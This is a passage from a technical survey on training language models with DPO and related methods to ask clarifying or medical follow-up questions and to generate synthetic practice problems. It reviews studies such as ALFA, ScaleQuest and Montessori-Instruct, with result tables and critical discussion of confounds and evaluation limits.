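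### Judging a clarifying question by the later turns

Another way to judge a question is to ask it and see whether the conversation goes better. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) applied this to ambiguous requests such as "Who is the highest paid football player?" GPT-4 assumed this meant association football, while Google's Gemini assumed American football. The researchers suspected that ordinary preference labelling encourages such guesses. An annotator who sees only the next reply may prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, since the benefit of the question comes later.

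They used existing datasets in which several annotators had answered the same query, and treated each distinct answer as a simulated user who wanted that answer. Scoring a clarifying question took three steps:

1. A simulator, given one user's expected answer, replied to the question as that user.
2. A model answered the original query in light of the reply.
3. The question's score was the share of users who got exactly the answer they expected.

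Suppose one user means American football and another means association football. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them, so it scores at most 0.5. Asking "Which sport do you mean?" can score 1. Asking "Which season do you mean?" leaves the sport unclear, so it scores at most 0.5. The direct answer wins ties, to discourage needless questions.

The researchers used SFT to teach three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to ask clarifying questions. They then sampled six questions per query from each SFT model, formed pairs and ran DPO with β = 0.1. For comparison, they labelled the same questions with an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The table gives F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answers and the expected ones.

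| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several direct answers, no question | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| SFT on clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO, single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| DPO, labels from later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The last two rows differ only in who or what judged the questions, so this is good evidence that the source of the labels matters. Single-turn labels helped Llama 2 but did little for the others.

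The scores probably overstate the benefit for real people, though. Asking a question improved the results even on unambiguous queries, where there was nothing to clarify. The simulated user had been given the expected answer, and the researchers removed only replies that contained it outright. A reply could still hint at the answer, which a real user who didn't know it could not do.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models to choose between asking and answering, with less success. The Llama 2 version asked a question in about 56% of cases and reached an F1 of 24.3, compared with 23.4 for choosing at random at the same rate. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

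### Labels from consequences since 2025

Both 2024 studies used small models that are now old. Researchers have since applied the idea of labelling a question by its consequences to longer conversations and harder tasks.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulated several further turns with a user and scored the whole conversation for success, length and engagement. Simulating more turns generally improved the results. In a test with 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with the comparison assistants, and people spent 10.4% less time. This evidence is valuable because most studies in this area rely on simulated users.

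In *Socratic Students* (Ambati, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a small "student" model asks questions of a stronger "teacher" that is not allowed to reveal the answer. The researchers sampled several questions at each turn, let the teacher reply to each, and marked as chosen the question that led the student to solve the problem most often. Training the student on its own questions with SFT and then DPO raised its success rate on mathematics problems by an average of 7 percentage points for one student model and 10 for another. The gains on coding were 0.6 and 5.2 points. Most of the benefit came from having a teacher at all, since even before this training the student did much better asking questions than working alone.

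Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, paired whole games instead of single questions. They used ten kinds of task, including 20 Questions, and preferred the game that succeeded in the fewest turns to a worse one drawn at random. The DPO loss counted only the text the model had written. Some of the skill carried over to new tasks. Training on other kinds of task raised the model's success at finding the best of several uncertain options from 42% to 62%. But a pair of whole games doesn't show which question made the difference.

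Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Asking for What Was Never Requested* by training Qwen3-8B, an open model, to search for the facts behind questions that take several steps to answer. At one point in a run, they sampled eight alternative questions, continued the run from each and usually preferred the one that led to the complete evidence sooner. With the same number of questions, the trained model found 89.5% of the required evidence on the hardest of three benchmarks, compared with 78.3% for the same model when it was only prompted. Without further training, its success rate in simulated retail customer service also rose from about 13% to 33%, although this test had only 25 tasks.

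It is less clear that people would prefer these questions. Two human raters agreed with the labelling rule on 65% and 68% of pairs, and with each other on 68%. The extra evidence did not detectably improve the final answers.

### DPO or reinforcement learning

Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared DPO directly with reinforcement learning in *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning*. Their model asked users what they wanted in a scientific diagram. The researchers listed a diagram's attributes, such as its layout and number of components, and estimated from 1,000 published figures how common each value was. They measured an answer's information gain as the total uncertainty of the attributes it settled. If half of all diagrams ran left to right and half top to bottom, settling the direction would gain 1 bit, but settling something that 99% of diagrams share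 would gain only 0.08 bits. This method drops the assumption that all possibilities are equally likely, but it still needs a fixed list of attributes.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in four ways. GRPO scores a group of outputs for the same input and favours those that score above the group's average. Its offline version used stored questions, as DPO does, while the online version kept generating new ones. People then compared images made from each model's final description.

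| Training | Information gained (bits) | Turns | Training cost (hours) | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 94.3 | 17.1 | 13 | 49% |
| DPO | 111.3 | 21.5 | 15 | 59% |
| Offline GRPO | 120.5 | 20.3 | 28.5 | 68% |
| Online GRPO | 115.8 | 22.0 | 93 | 69% |

DPO achieved most of the improvement over SFT with two more hours of training. It used only the best and worst question in each group, whereas offline GRPO used all of them, which may explain part of the remaining gap. With a second image generator, the win rates were much closer, at 57% for DPO and 61% for offline GRPO. Wu and colleagues found no consistent winner either. PPO did best on document editing and coding, while DPO did best on mathematics, particularly when new pairs were generated during training.

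Reinforcement learning can also do without the candidate list in 20 Questions, provided the secret word is known during training. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) rewarded each question by how much its answer raised the log-probability that the questioner itself assigned to the secret word. Their 4-billion-parameter model won 33.7% of games, compared with 13.3% after SFT alone and 24.4% when the reward depended only on the outcome and efficiency of play. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 670 billion parameters, won 14.4%.

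### When to ask and when to stop

A preference between two questions contains no information about whether to ask either one. When Levy and colleagues trained only on such pairs, the model stopped 99% of the time once it had all the evidence, but it also stopped too early more often than the untrained model. They then added pairs that ranked asking above stopping while evidence was missing. The model then continued about 94% of the time when it should, up from 86%, but stopped only 43% of the time once it had all the evidence.

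*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives the two decisions separate rewards in GRPO. One reward measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer under a frozen model, so the measure doesn't shift as the generator changes. The other adds 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, and subtracts 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. On questions about financial tables, the 7-billion-parameter SFT model never asked for clarification. After reinforcement learning, it asked about 87% of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones, and its F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The second reward requires training queries labelled as ambiguous or clear.

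## Follow-up questions in medical consultations

A doctor taking a patient's history has no complete list of what might be wrong, so a program cannot calculate how far a question will narrow the list. *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions A Case Study in Clinical Reasoning* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a good question by its qualities. Its method, ALFA ("alignment via fine-grained attributes"), starts from questions put to real patients online. A large model rewrites each question to make it better or worse in one respect, and DPO trains a smaller model to prefer the better version.

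The researchers had judges compare the trained models' questions, and used a simulated consultation to test whether the questions led to the right answer. The two measures sometimes disagreed sharply.

### Six attributes of a good question

Li and colleagues took their attributes from research on communication, psychology and clinical interviewing. The first three apply to questions in general and the last three to medicine.

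| Attribute | What a good question does |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Has one plain meaning |
| Focus | Addresses a specific gap in what the doctor knows |
| Answerability | Asks for something the patient can tell, in words the patient understands |
| Medical accuracy | Agrees with established medical knowledge |
| Diagnostic relevance | Helps to separate the possible diagnoses |
| Avoiding diagnostic bias | Doesn't lead the patient towards a particular diagnosis |

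The goal is split up because people disagree about which of two questions is better overall. They should find it easier to agree on which one is clearer, or which one uses words a patient won't know.

### Making the pairs

The questions came from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people describe health problems and other users reply, some of them clinicians whose credentials the moderators have checked. The researchers collected 17,425 threads containing 24,263 follow-up questions, but the threads contain no ready-made preference pairs.

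The researchers therefore sampled 4,463 questions for training and had Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, write the alternatives. Its prompt contained the patient's post, the original question, a definition of one attribute and an instruction to change only that attribute. It wrote an improved and a worsened version for each of the six attributes.

The table shows how this works for focus. The first and last questions are Li and colleagues' examples of the attribute, and the middle one is invented.

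| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Improved | Do you have a family history of breast cancer? |
| Original | Does cancer run in your family? |
| Worsened | Has anyone in your family been sick? |

Three versions give three preference pairs: improved over original, improved over worsened, and original over worsened. With six attributes and 4,463 questions, that makes 80,334 pairs. Both questions in a pair respond to the same post, as the DPO derivation requires. However, Reddit users and a much larger model wrote the questions, so the pairs are not on-policy. Training on pairs that differ by only a few words may also lower the probability of both outputs, which a later section covers.

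The example also shows how hard it is to change one attribute alone. The question about breast cancer is more focused than the one about sickness, but it is also clearer and, for many patients, more relevant to the diagnosis, and the label doesn't separate these differences.

To check the rewrites, GPT-4o ranked the three versions on the intended attribute, with access to the eventual conclusion of the case. The researchers dropped every pair that it ranked in the wrong order, which removed 13.9% of the pairs and left 69,141. GPT-4o agreed with the intended order for 96% of the pairs comparing an improved version with a worsened one, but for only 79% of those comparing the original with a worsened one. Disagreement was most common for clarity. No person checked the rewrites, so it is unclear whether the failures came from the model that wrote them or the model that ranked them.

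### One model or six

Li and colleagues combined the attributes in two ways when training with DPO. The simpler way, data mixing, puts all the pairs into one dataset and trains one model. The other, policy fusion, trains a separate model for each attribute and then averages their parameters into a single model.

They used a β of 2, far above the 0.1 in earlier examples. With a β of 2, a pair reaches a margin of 3 once the gap between its two log-probabilities has moved by 1.5. With a β of 0.1, the gap would have to move by 30. They also tried 0.1, 1 and 4 and saw little difference, perhaps because training was so short. They made one pass through the data in batches of 256 pairs, which is about 45 updates for each single-attribute model and 270 for the model trained on everything.

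### The simulated consultation

The test used MediQ, an existing simulator in which one model plays the patient and another the clinician. OpenAI's o1 turned 302 held-out threads into cases. Each case has initial information, a fuller patient record, and a four-option multiple-choice question based on what the patient wanted to know. The correct answer came from the conclusion reached in the thread.

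In each consultation, the clinician starts with only the initial information. It can ask follow-up questions, which the simulated patient answers from the record, and must eventually choose an answer. The trained model only writes the questions. An untrained Llama 3.1 8B decides whether to keep asking and picks the final answer, so any difference in accuracy between two trained models should come from their questions.

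Health workers recruited online reviewed the cases and found all the multiple-choice questions plausible, but their majority answer matched the official one in only 88.6% of the 298 cases counted. That leaves about 34 cases with a doubtful answer key, which matters because many of the differences below amount to fewer than ten cases.

The table gives the accuracy of models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's question to one from the same model before training.

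| Training | Win rate, 3B | Accuracy, 3B | Win rate, 8B | Accuracy, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.00% | 73.51% | 50.00% | 72.52% |
| SFT on human questions | 61.04% | 78.98% | 58.23% | 85.08% |
| SFT on improved rewrites | 62.50% | 82.12% | 60.32% | 85.76% |
| SFT on both | 62.50% | 83.77% | 54.68% | 85.76% |
| DPO, "better or worse" pairs | 65.89% | 83.77% | 66.05% | 85.76% |
| DPO, six attributes, mixed data | 68.55% | 85.01% | 68.23% | 88.74% |
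| DPO, six attributes, merged models | 64.97% | 87.75% | 65.13% | 88.08% |

The study's headline result is that ALFA cut diagnostic errors by 56.6%, from a rate of 27.48% for the untrained model to 11.92% for the merged 8B model. But SFT on the human questions had already lowered the rate to 14.92%, so DPO cut the remaining errors by about 20%. Of the 302 cases, the untrained model got 83 wrong, the SFT model about 45 and the ALFA model 36. The nine-case difference between the SFT and ALFA models could be due to chance.

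The results are stronger at 3B, where the merged model made 42% fewer errors than the model trained on human questions, a difference of about 26 cases. So the larger model got most of its improvement from imitating people, while the smaller one gained much more from the preference pairs.

### What produced the gain

Some of the gain could come from the rewritten questions rather than the training method. To test this, the researchers used SFT to train models on the human questions and the improved rewrites. ALFA still did better, by twelve cases at 3B and seven at 8B. The SFT models weren't trained on the worsened versions, so the result fits the idea that learning from rejected outputs helps.

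The researchers also tested whether splitting quality into attributes helped. They had the large model rewrite questions to be simply "better" or "worse", then trained on those rewrites with DPO. Accuracy was 4 points lower than ALFA's at 3B and 2.3 points lower at 8B, although GPT-4o judged the questions slightly better. Medical workers ranked questions from the two 3B models, and both models had a win rate of 59.4%.

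This comparison has two serious confounds. The "better or worse" dataset contained 12,939 pairs after filtering, less than a fifth as many as the six attributes provided together. ALFA's models were also averages of six, and averaging alone can improve a model. A fairer control would have given the single instruction six times per question and averaged six models trained on the results.

In another of the study's experiments, the researchers trained on the three medical attributes alone, then on the three general ones alone. Accuracy was 86.09% with the medical set and 81.79% with the general set, although the two are similar in size, at about 36,000 and 33,000 pairs. The general set also did worse than the "better or worse" pairs, despite being two and a half times as large. The number of pairs therefore can't explain all the differences in accuracy, and the choice of attributes seems to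 matter too. The researchers also removed one attribute at a time from the full set. Accuracy fell most, from 87.75% to 81.79%, when they left out the avoidance of diagnostic bias. Removing any other attribute lowered it by 2.6 to 3.6 points.

The results for merging models are less clear. Li and colleagues argue that keeping the attributes separate for longer improves diagnosis, and at 3B the merged model beat the one trained on mixed data by about eight cases. But at 8B the model trained on mixed data won by two cases and had the highest accuracy in the study.

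Filtering has more consistent support, though the gains are small. Dropping the 13.9% of pairs that GPT-4o ordered differently raised the 3B model's accuracy from 85.43% to 87.75% (about seven more correct cases) and the 8B model's from 86.09% to 88.08% (about six more).

### When better-looking questions don't help

Li and colleagues also trained 3B models with PPO, using reward models trained on the same preference pairs. This allowed a third way of combining attributes, called reward fusion, in which they trained one reward model per attribute and averaged the models' parameters before PPO.

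| 3B model | Win rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, mixed data | 68.55% | 85.01% |
| PPO, mixed data | 97.34% | 84.77% |
| PPO, averaged reward models | 97.98% | 84.44% |
| DPO, merged models | 64.97% | 87.75% |
| PPO, merged models | 64.84% | 86.75% |

The first two rows are the most instructive because the models learned from the same pairs. GPT-4o preferred the PPO model's questions to the untrained model's 97% of the time, compared with 69% for DPO, but the PPO model's diagnostic accuracy was no higher. It got about nine more cases wrong than the merged DPO model.

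GPT-4o judged the questions and had also filtered the training pairs, so its preferences could have entered the reward model and led PPO to over-optimise for them. But the medical workers liked the PPO questions too. When they ranked questions written for 100 patient posts, the model trained with averaged rewards had a win rate of 86.3%. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the win rates from GPT-4o and from the medical workers. This suggests that both favoured the PPO questions, but the correlation was calculated from only a handful of models, one of which was far ahead of the rest, so it is little evidence of whether GPT-4o can separate models of similar quality.

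A judge who sees only a follow-up question has to guess how useful the answer will be. In one printed example, a woman wrote that her husband woke up drenched in sweat and also sweated throughout the day. The top-ranked question, from PPO, asked whether the sweating felt like intense heat or mild warmth and whether it affected his whole body. This question is detailed and looks much better than the lowest-ranked one, which asked how a physician had made "that diagnosis" when the post didn't mention any diagnosis of the sweating. But the PPO question didn't ask about sertraline, an antidepressant listed in the post that commonly causes sweating.

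Flaws in the simulator could also hide a real improvement. The patient record comes from a Reddit thread, so it contains only what the patient volunteered and what people in the thread asked about. If a model asks a useful question that nobody in the thread asked, the simulated patient has no answer. The test therefore favours questions like the original ones and can give little credit for better ones.

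The model that picks the final answer is another limit. Given the complete record, it answered 262 cases (86.75%) correctly. Li and colleagues describe this as an upper bound, but three of their DPO models exceeded it, with between 265 and 268 correct. They attribute this to questions that guide the clinician's reasoning as well as collecting facts. They may be right, but a lead of three to six cases could also be chance. A question that names a condition might also hint at the right answer even when the patient has nothing to add. The 8B model trained by plain SFT came within about five cases of the full-record score, which makes it hard to show that one method beats another.

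The PPO result is therefore not good evidence that PPO's questions would be worse for real patients. It does show that judged quality can improve greatly without changing the measured outcome. A developer who looked only at the win rates would have chosen one of the two PPO models with the lowest accuracy in that table.

Li and colleagues also ran the 3B models on MedQA, a set of harder medical exam questions they had not used in training. ALFA's models generally matched or beat the model trained on "better or worse" pairs. This is encouraging, but the test again used a simulated patient, and questions on a public forum differ from the way a clinician takes a history in person.

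### Scoring medical questions by the diagnosis

Later researchers have mostly based the training signal on the outcome of the consultation. *Note2Chat* (2026) still uses DPO, but compares whole consultations. It scores simulated dialogues, with a penalty for length, and pairs high-ranked dialogues with low-ranked ones, giving 11,403 pairs. As with whole games of 20 Questions, such a pair doesn't show which question made the difference.

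Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ProMed*, used reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each question. They began with a full list of facts about each training patient and measured how much each fact helped a model reach the correct answer. This is difficult because medical facts often matter in combination. For example, appendicitis becomes likely when a patient has a raised white blood cell count, tenderness in the lower right abdomen and pain when a doctor releases pressure on it, but any one of these alone is much weaker evidence.

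Their solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. It averages a fact's contribution across every order in which the facts could arrive. Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.25 with no facts, 0.3 with either of two facts and 0.9 with both. The first fact to arrive raises the log-probability by 0.18, and the second raises it by 1.10. Each fact gets the average, 0.64. A method that scored the first question only by its immediate effect would give it 0.18, although both facts were needed to reach a probability of 0.9.

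A question's reward depends on the importance of the new facts it uncovers. Calculating each fact's importance exactly would mean testing every subset of the facts, so Ding and colleagues estimate it from random orderings. They report an average improvement of 6.29% over the best earlier methods.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PCQC*, compared alternative questions at the same point in a consultation, which is closer to the preference pairs in ALFA. Their 8-billion-parameter model proposes four questions. A simulated patient with access to the full case answers all four, including the three that the model won't go on to ask. A separate frozen model then reads the dialogue with each question and answer added, and reports the probability of the correct diagnosis. Each question's credit is

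credit = (its probability − average of the four) / standard deviation of the four

If the probabilities are 0.30, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.60, the credits are −0.74, −0.37, −0.37 and 1.48. Reinforcement learning makes the last question more likely and the others less likely. The training also includes GRPO on whole consultations, with a reward for a correct final diagnosis.

Across four sets of simulated cases, the model's average accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 58.7% for GRPO alone and 49.5% for the SFT model that both started from. It asked about 1.5 questions per case, while the GRPO model asked 2.3. The accuracy gain over GRPO varied between sets, and on one set of 150 exam cases the two methods were nearly level, at 61.8% and 61.6%.

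A further experiment isolated the effect of training on candidate questions the model never asked. With the same number of full consultations per case, accuracy on three of the sets was 49.4% when only the final diagnosis earned a reward, 54.2% when the scoring model also judged the question asked, and 59.6% when training compared and used all four candidate questions.

The researchers also tested whether their score for a question predicted the result of the consultation, which ALFA's win rates had failed to do. They took 128 cases, generated four opening questions for each, and continued the consultation eight times from every question. Consultations that began with the highest-scoring question ended in the correct diagnosis 65.1% of the time, compared with 60.9% for those that began with a randomly chosen question. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.4 to 7.0 percentage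 points. The score therefore modestly predicts what happens later in the simulation. However, it requires the correct diagnosis and the full patient record during training, while ALFA requires neither to make its pairs.

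## Problems written to train other models

Developers also use generators to write practice problems for other models. A good problem improves the model that trains on it, but this is hard to judge from the problem alone. Two studies trained such generators with DPO but labelled their preference pairs differently. In *Unleashing LLM Reasoning Capability via Scalable Question Synthesis from Scratch*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite each problem to make it more solvable or more difficult, and labelled the rewrite as preferred. In *Montessori-Instruct*, Li, Yu and Xiong (2024) trained a student model on each item for a single step and labelled the items that helped it as preferred.

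### Turning a problem solver into a problem writer

The first method, ScaleQuest, starts from Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, an open model trained to solve mathematics problems. Chat models learn from conversations in which a user's message precedes each reply, so a model given only the marker that opens the user's turn continues with something a user might write. For this model, that is usually a mathematics problem. But its chat training had scored only the replies, and the problems it wrote were poor. A judge model found that only 37.3% of them could be solved.

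The first stage, question fine-tuning, is ordinary SFT on about 15,000 problems without their solutions. The problems come from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Each problem is followed by an end marker, so that the model learns to stop there instead of solving it. The researchers made only one pass through the data because more passes might have led the model to memorise the problems.

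To check for memorisation, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on GSM8K alone and another on MATH alone. The two copies wrote problems with a similar spread of difficulty, which matched neither training set. The researchers conclude that this fine-tuning stage brings out an ability the model already had.

### Rewritten problems as preference pairs

Many of the fine-tuned generator's problems were still unsolvable or too easy. The researchers sampled 10,000 of them and had another model rewrite each one. Models struggled to improve solvability and difficulty together, so the researchers randomly picked one of the two for each rewrite to improve. In each preference pair, the rewrite was the chosen output and the original was the rejected one. The table condenses three of the study's examples.

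| Aim | Original (rejected) | Rewrite (chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| Solvability | Of ten survivors, four are men, and there are three times as many women as men. How many are children? | Of ten survivors, four are men, and there are as many women as men. How many are children? |
| Solvability | How many sides does a regular polygon have? | A regular polygon has interior angles of 120 degrees. How many sides does it have? |
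| Difficulty | How many four-digit positive integers are there? | How many four-digit integers have no repeated digit and an even digit sum? |

The first original is impossible because it implies twelve women among ten people.

The researchers compared three rewriters. GPT-4o, used as the judge, rated 72.2% of the original problems as solvable. This share rose to 86.7% after rewriting by Llama 3.1 70B and to 83.7% with GPT-4o mini, but fell to 71.2% with Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, the model the generator came from. The researchers suspect that this model followed the rewriting instructions badly. Rewriting for difficulty had a clearer effect, raising the share of hard problems from 11.3% to 38.9%.

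The medical study in the previous section used a second model to check its rewrites and dropped about 14% of the pairs. ScaleQuest treats every rewrite as better than the original, although even the best rewriter left 13% of problems unsolvable. One printed difficulty rewrite starts from a problem in which 15 numbers have an average of 32, and the solver must find the extra number that would raise the average to 34. The answer is 64. In the rewrite, one of the 15 numbers first changes from an unstated value to 30, and the solver must also find the standard deviation of all 16. Neither question now has a definite answer, so this pair trains the generator to prefer an unsolvable problem.

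The two instructions also conflict. The solvability prompt requires a problem with a single numerical answer, but two of the three printed difficulty rewrites require several numerical answers.

### A loss without an input

Ding and colleagues call their second stage question preference optimisation (QPO). Its loss is

L_QPO = −average of log σ( β log (π_θ(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β log (π_θ(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)) )

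This is the DPO loss without the input x. The generator still receives the opening marker, but the marker is the same for every problem and so carries no information.

A single partition function covers all outputs, so any two problems can form a valid pair, even one on geometry and one on algebra. ScaleQuest, however, only pairs each problem with a close rewrite of it.

The reward also scores every problem on one scale, and the best generator still multiplies each problem's reference probability by e^(r(y)/β) before normalising. Suppose 75% of the reference policy's problems are solvable, and these all have a reward 1 higher than the rest. With β = 1, the odds of a solvable problem rise from 3 to 3e ≈ 8.2, so the share rises to 89%. The probability of each solvable problem grows by the same factor, so the mix of topics among them stays the same. But if rewriters tend to favour, say, long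 problems with several parts, the output shifts towards those.

A generator that writes questions about supplied passages gets some variety from the passages. ScaleQuest gives its generator no input, so every problem comes from the same distribution, and narrowing that distribution would make the entire dataset less varied. The researchers therefore trained a second generator, based on DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, which tended to write simpler problems with more everyday settings. They then trained Mistral-7B on 400,000 problems with solutions. Its average score on four mathematics tests was 49.8 with the DeepSeekMath generator's problems, 50.3 with the Qwen2 generator's and 52.0 with a mixture.

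### What the preference stage added

The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B on data from each stage of the method. Difficulty in the table is a judge model's average rating, on a scale from 20 (very easy) to 100 (very hard). The last column shows the average score on GSM8K, MATH and two harder tests.

| Training data | Solvable problems | Difficulty | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's problems | 37.3% | 49.8 | 44.1 |
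| After question fine-tuning | 75.4% | 50.3 | 52.9 |
| After QPO | 83.6% | 51.7 | 53.3 |
| After filtering and response selection | not given | not given | 55.1 |

QPO raised the share of solvable problems by 8 percentage points but barely changed their difficulty. The model trained on the problems gained only 0.4 points, mostly on a college-level test, and a difference that small could be chance. Question fine-tuning accounts for 8.8 of the 11 points gained in total, and the final step for 1.8. The final step both removed unsolvable problems and selected better solutions, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

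The preference stage may be more useful for saving computation. It raised the share of solvable problems from 75.4% to 83.6%, so a developer needs to generate about 10% fewer problems to get the same number of solvable ones. More preference pairs improved both solvability and difficulty, but the gains levelled off at around 20,000 pairs.

The generators' problems still needed a lot of filtering. Of the two million they wrote, the researchers removed 20.1% for not being in English, 19.4% for being unsolvable and 9.2% for being too easy. The preference pairs had not been designed to control the language of the problems. The researchers judged difficulty using a small model that predicted how often a particular solver would fail on a problem, a cruder method than the item response theory used for exams. About a million problems remained. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct then wrote five solutions to each,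 and a reward model picked the best.

These solutions explain most of ScaleQuest's reported lead of 5.6 to 11.5 points over earlier datasets. The lead is largest over NuminaMath, a large collection that includes many competition problems. DeepSeekMath-7B scored 46.9 after training on NuminaMath and 58.4 after training on ScaleQuest. When the researchers replaced NuminaMath's solutions with ones made by their own method, its score rose to 57.1, so about 10 of the 11.5 points came from the solutions. With other base models, ScaleQuest's lead after the same replacement was between 0.9 and 3.4 points. This is still a good result for synthetic problems, but little of it is due to DPO.

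A simplified version supports this reading. It used Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct for every step except scoring solutions, including rewriting, which that model had done badly. With 400,000 training examples, its average score was 60.4, compared with 62.1 for the full method. It also had only one generator, so the poor rewriter can explain at most part of the difference.

Producing the million examples took 523 GPU-hours and cost about $680 at cloud prices. The researchers estimate that this is a tenth of what GPT-4o would have cost.

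### Labels from a student's progress

ScaleQuest assumes that a model learns most from difficult but solvable problems. Li and colleagues instead measured how much a model learns. Their generator, the "teacher", was Llama 3 8B Instruct, and it wrote general instructions rather than mathematics problems. Given eight example instructions, it wrote a new one and then answered it. The instruction and its response form one training item for the student.

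The influence of an item is the fall in the student's loss on a fixed set of reference data after one training step on that item:

influence = L_ref(student before the step) − L_ref(student after the step)

If the loss falls from 1.500 to 1.498, the influence is 0.002. A negative influence means the item made the student worse on the reference data, which here were instructions with responses written by GPT-4.

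For a small step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η, this is approximately

influence ≈ η × (∇L_ref · ∇L_item)

The dot product is positive when the change that reduces the loss on the item also reduces the loss on the reference data. The researchers used a more complicated optimiser, so the formula is only a guide to what they measured.

Statisticians developed influence functions to estimate how a fully trained model would change if one example had more weight. This involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. The effect of a single training step is much easier to measure, but it shows only how useful the item is to the student at that moment. The researchers found that the share of helpful items fell as the student learned.

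To make the pairs, the researchers first trained the student on 1,000 items so that it could follow instructions. The teacher then wrote four instructions for each prompt and one response to each instruction, which left about 10,000 items after the researchers removed near-duplicates. They measured each item's influence separately, starting from the same saved copy of the student each time. Within each prompt, they paired instructions that had positive influence with instructions that had negative influence. They then trained the teacher on the resulting 6,792 pairs with DPO at β = 0.1.

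The pairs share an input and are on-policy, but their labels are rougher than the formula suggests. They depend only on the sign of the influence, so a tiny benefit and a large one get the same label. The influence also depends on the teacher's response, while DPO changes only the probability of the instruction. A good instruction can therefore become the rejected output because the teacher happened to answer it badly.

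The chosen instructions in the printed examples are requests for the best way to transport a parcel across a congested city and for a script about recycling. The rejected ones are requests for a 100-word explanation of artificial intelligence and for a translation of one sentence. After DPO, the teacher wrote longer instructions and fewer requests to translate or calculate.

### Results and computing cost

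The researchers trained new students on 10,000 items from each source. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B as the student. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each student's responses with those of the student taught by the untrained teacher. The second win rate corrects for GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long responses. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

| Source of the training items | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
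|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained teacher | 50% | 50% | 6.49 |
| GPT-4o as teacher | 56.4% | 55.0% | 5.92 |
| DPO teacher, GPT-4o's scores as labels | 54.9% | 53.4% | 6.73 |
| DPO teacher, student's training loss as labels | 55.0% | 52.3% | 6.66 |
| DPO teacher, influence as labels | 58.6% | 54.9% | 6.90 |
| The same after a second round | 60.2% | 56.8% | 7.09 |

Rows three to five are the most useful comparison because they differ only in how the researchers labelled the pairs. Labels based on influence did best on all three measures, though their lead over labels based on GPT-4o's scores shrank from 3.7 to 1.5 points after the correction for length. Labels based on the student's training loss, a rough measure of how difficult an item is for that student, did worse than influence, which suggests that difficulty alone is a poor guide to what helps.

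The improvement was mostly in open-ended responses. After two rounds, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.1% on GSM8K but fell from 31.9% to 31.2% on a set of hard science questions. The study's headline figure is a 46% relative improvement on MT-Bench, but the score itself rose by 6%. The 46% seems to compare how far each student improved on the model before fine-tuning, which was 1.31 points after the first round and 0.89 with the untrained teacher.

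The first-round win rate also depended on the source of the example instructions. It fell to 54.8% when they came from a less similar collection and rose to 61.4% when they came from AlpacaEval itself.

Measuring influence is slow. For the 8-billion-parameter student, loading the saved copy, training it for one step and testing it took a total of about 13 seconds per item, and the researchers spread this work over eight GPUs. The whole process, including training the final student, averaged 5.8 seconds per item of final data, compared with 0.49 seconds for the untrained teacher. For 10,000 items, that is about 16 hours instead of about 80 minutes.

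Using a smaller student takes less compute. The researchers trained a teacher on the preferences of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and the teacher's data also improved four larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. This transfer is convenient, but it weakens the claim that the method tailors data to a particular student, because the teacher may mostly have learned to write instructions that are useful to any model.

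### Judging the problem or measuring its effect

Rewriting is cheap and needs no student model, but its labels depend on the developer's view of a good problem and on the rewriter's ability to produce one. Influence measures whether a problem helps the student, though only over one training step and only as far as the reference data reflects what the student should learn. Influence did better than GPT-4o's scores, but GPT-4o rated instructions rather than rewriting them, so the comparison doesn't directly test influence against ScaleQuest's method.

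Pairs made by rewriting can include problems that the generator would rarely have written, whereas pairs made by ranking on influence include only problems it already writes. A later section explains how DPO handles pairs with problems the generator would rarely write.

The difference in time would matter less for a large dataset, because a developer measures influence only to train the teacher. At the speeds above, that training would add about a tenth to the time needed for a million items. However, Li and colleagues tested only 10,000 items, and they warn that larger datasets might contain more repetition.

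Neither study compared DPO with fine-tuning the generator on the chosen outputs alone, so it is unclear how much either generator learned from its rejected outputs. The closest test was to include the most influential items as examples in the untrained teacher's prompt, which gave a win rate of only 48.1%.

### Difficult problems without preference pairs

*ScaleDiff* (Pei, Pan and colleagues, 2025) built its generator much as ScaleQuest does, but omitted the preference stage and selected difficult problems for SFT. It identified these with AdaptThink, an existing model that reasons at length only when it needs to. AdaptThink's first token shows whether it will reason at length, so sorting a problem takes a single step. It classed 192,000 of 558,000 existing problems as difficult.

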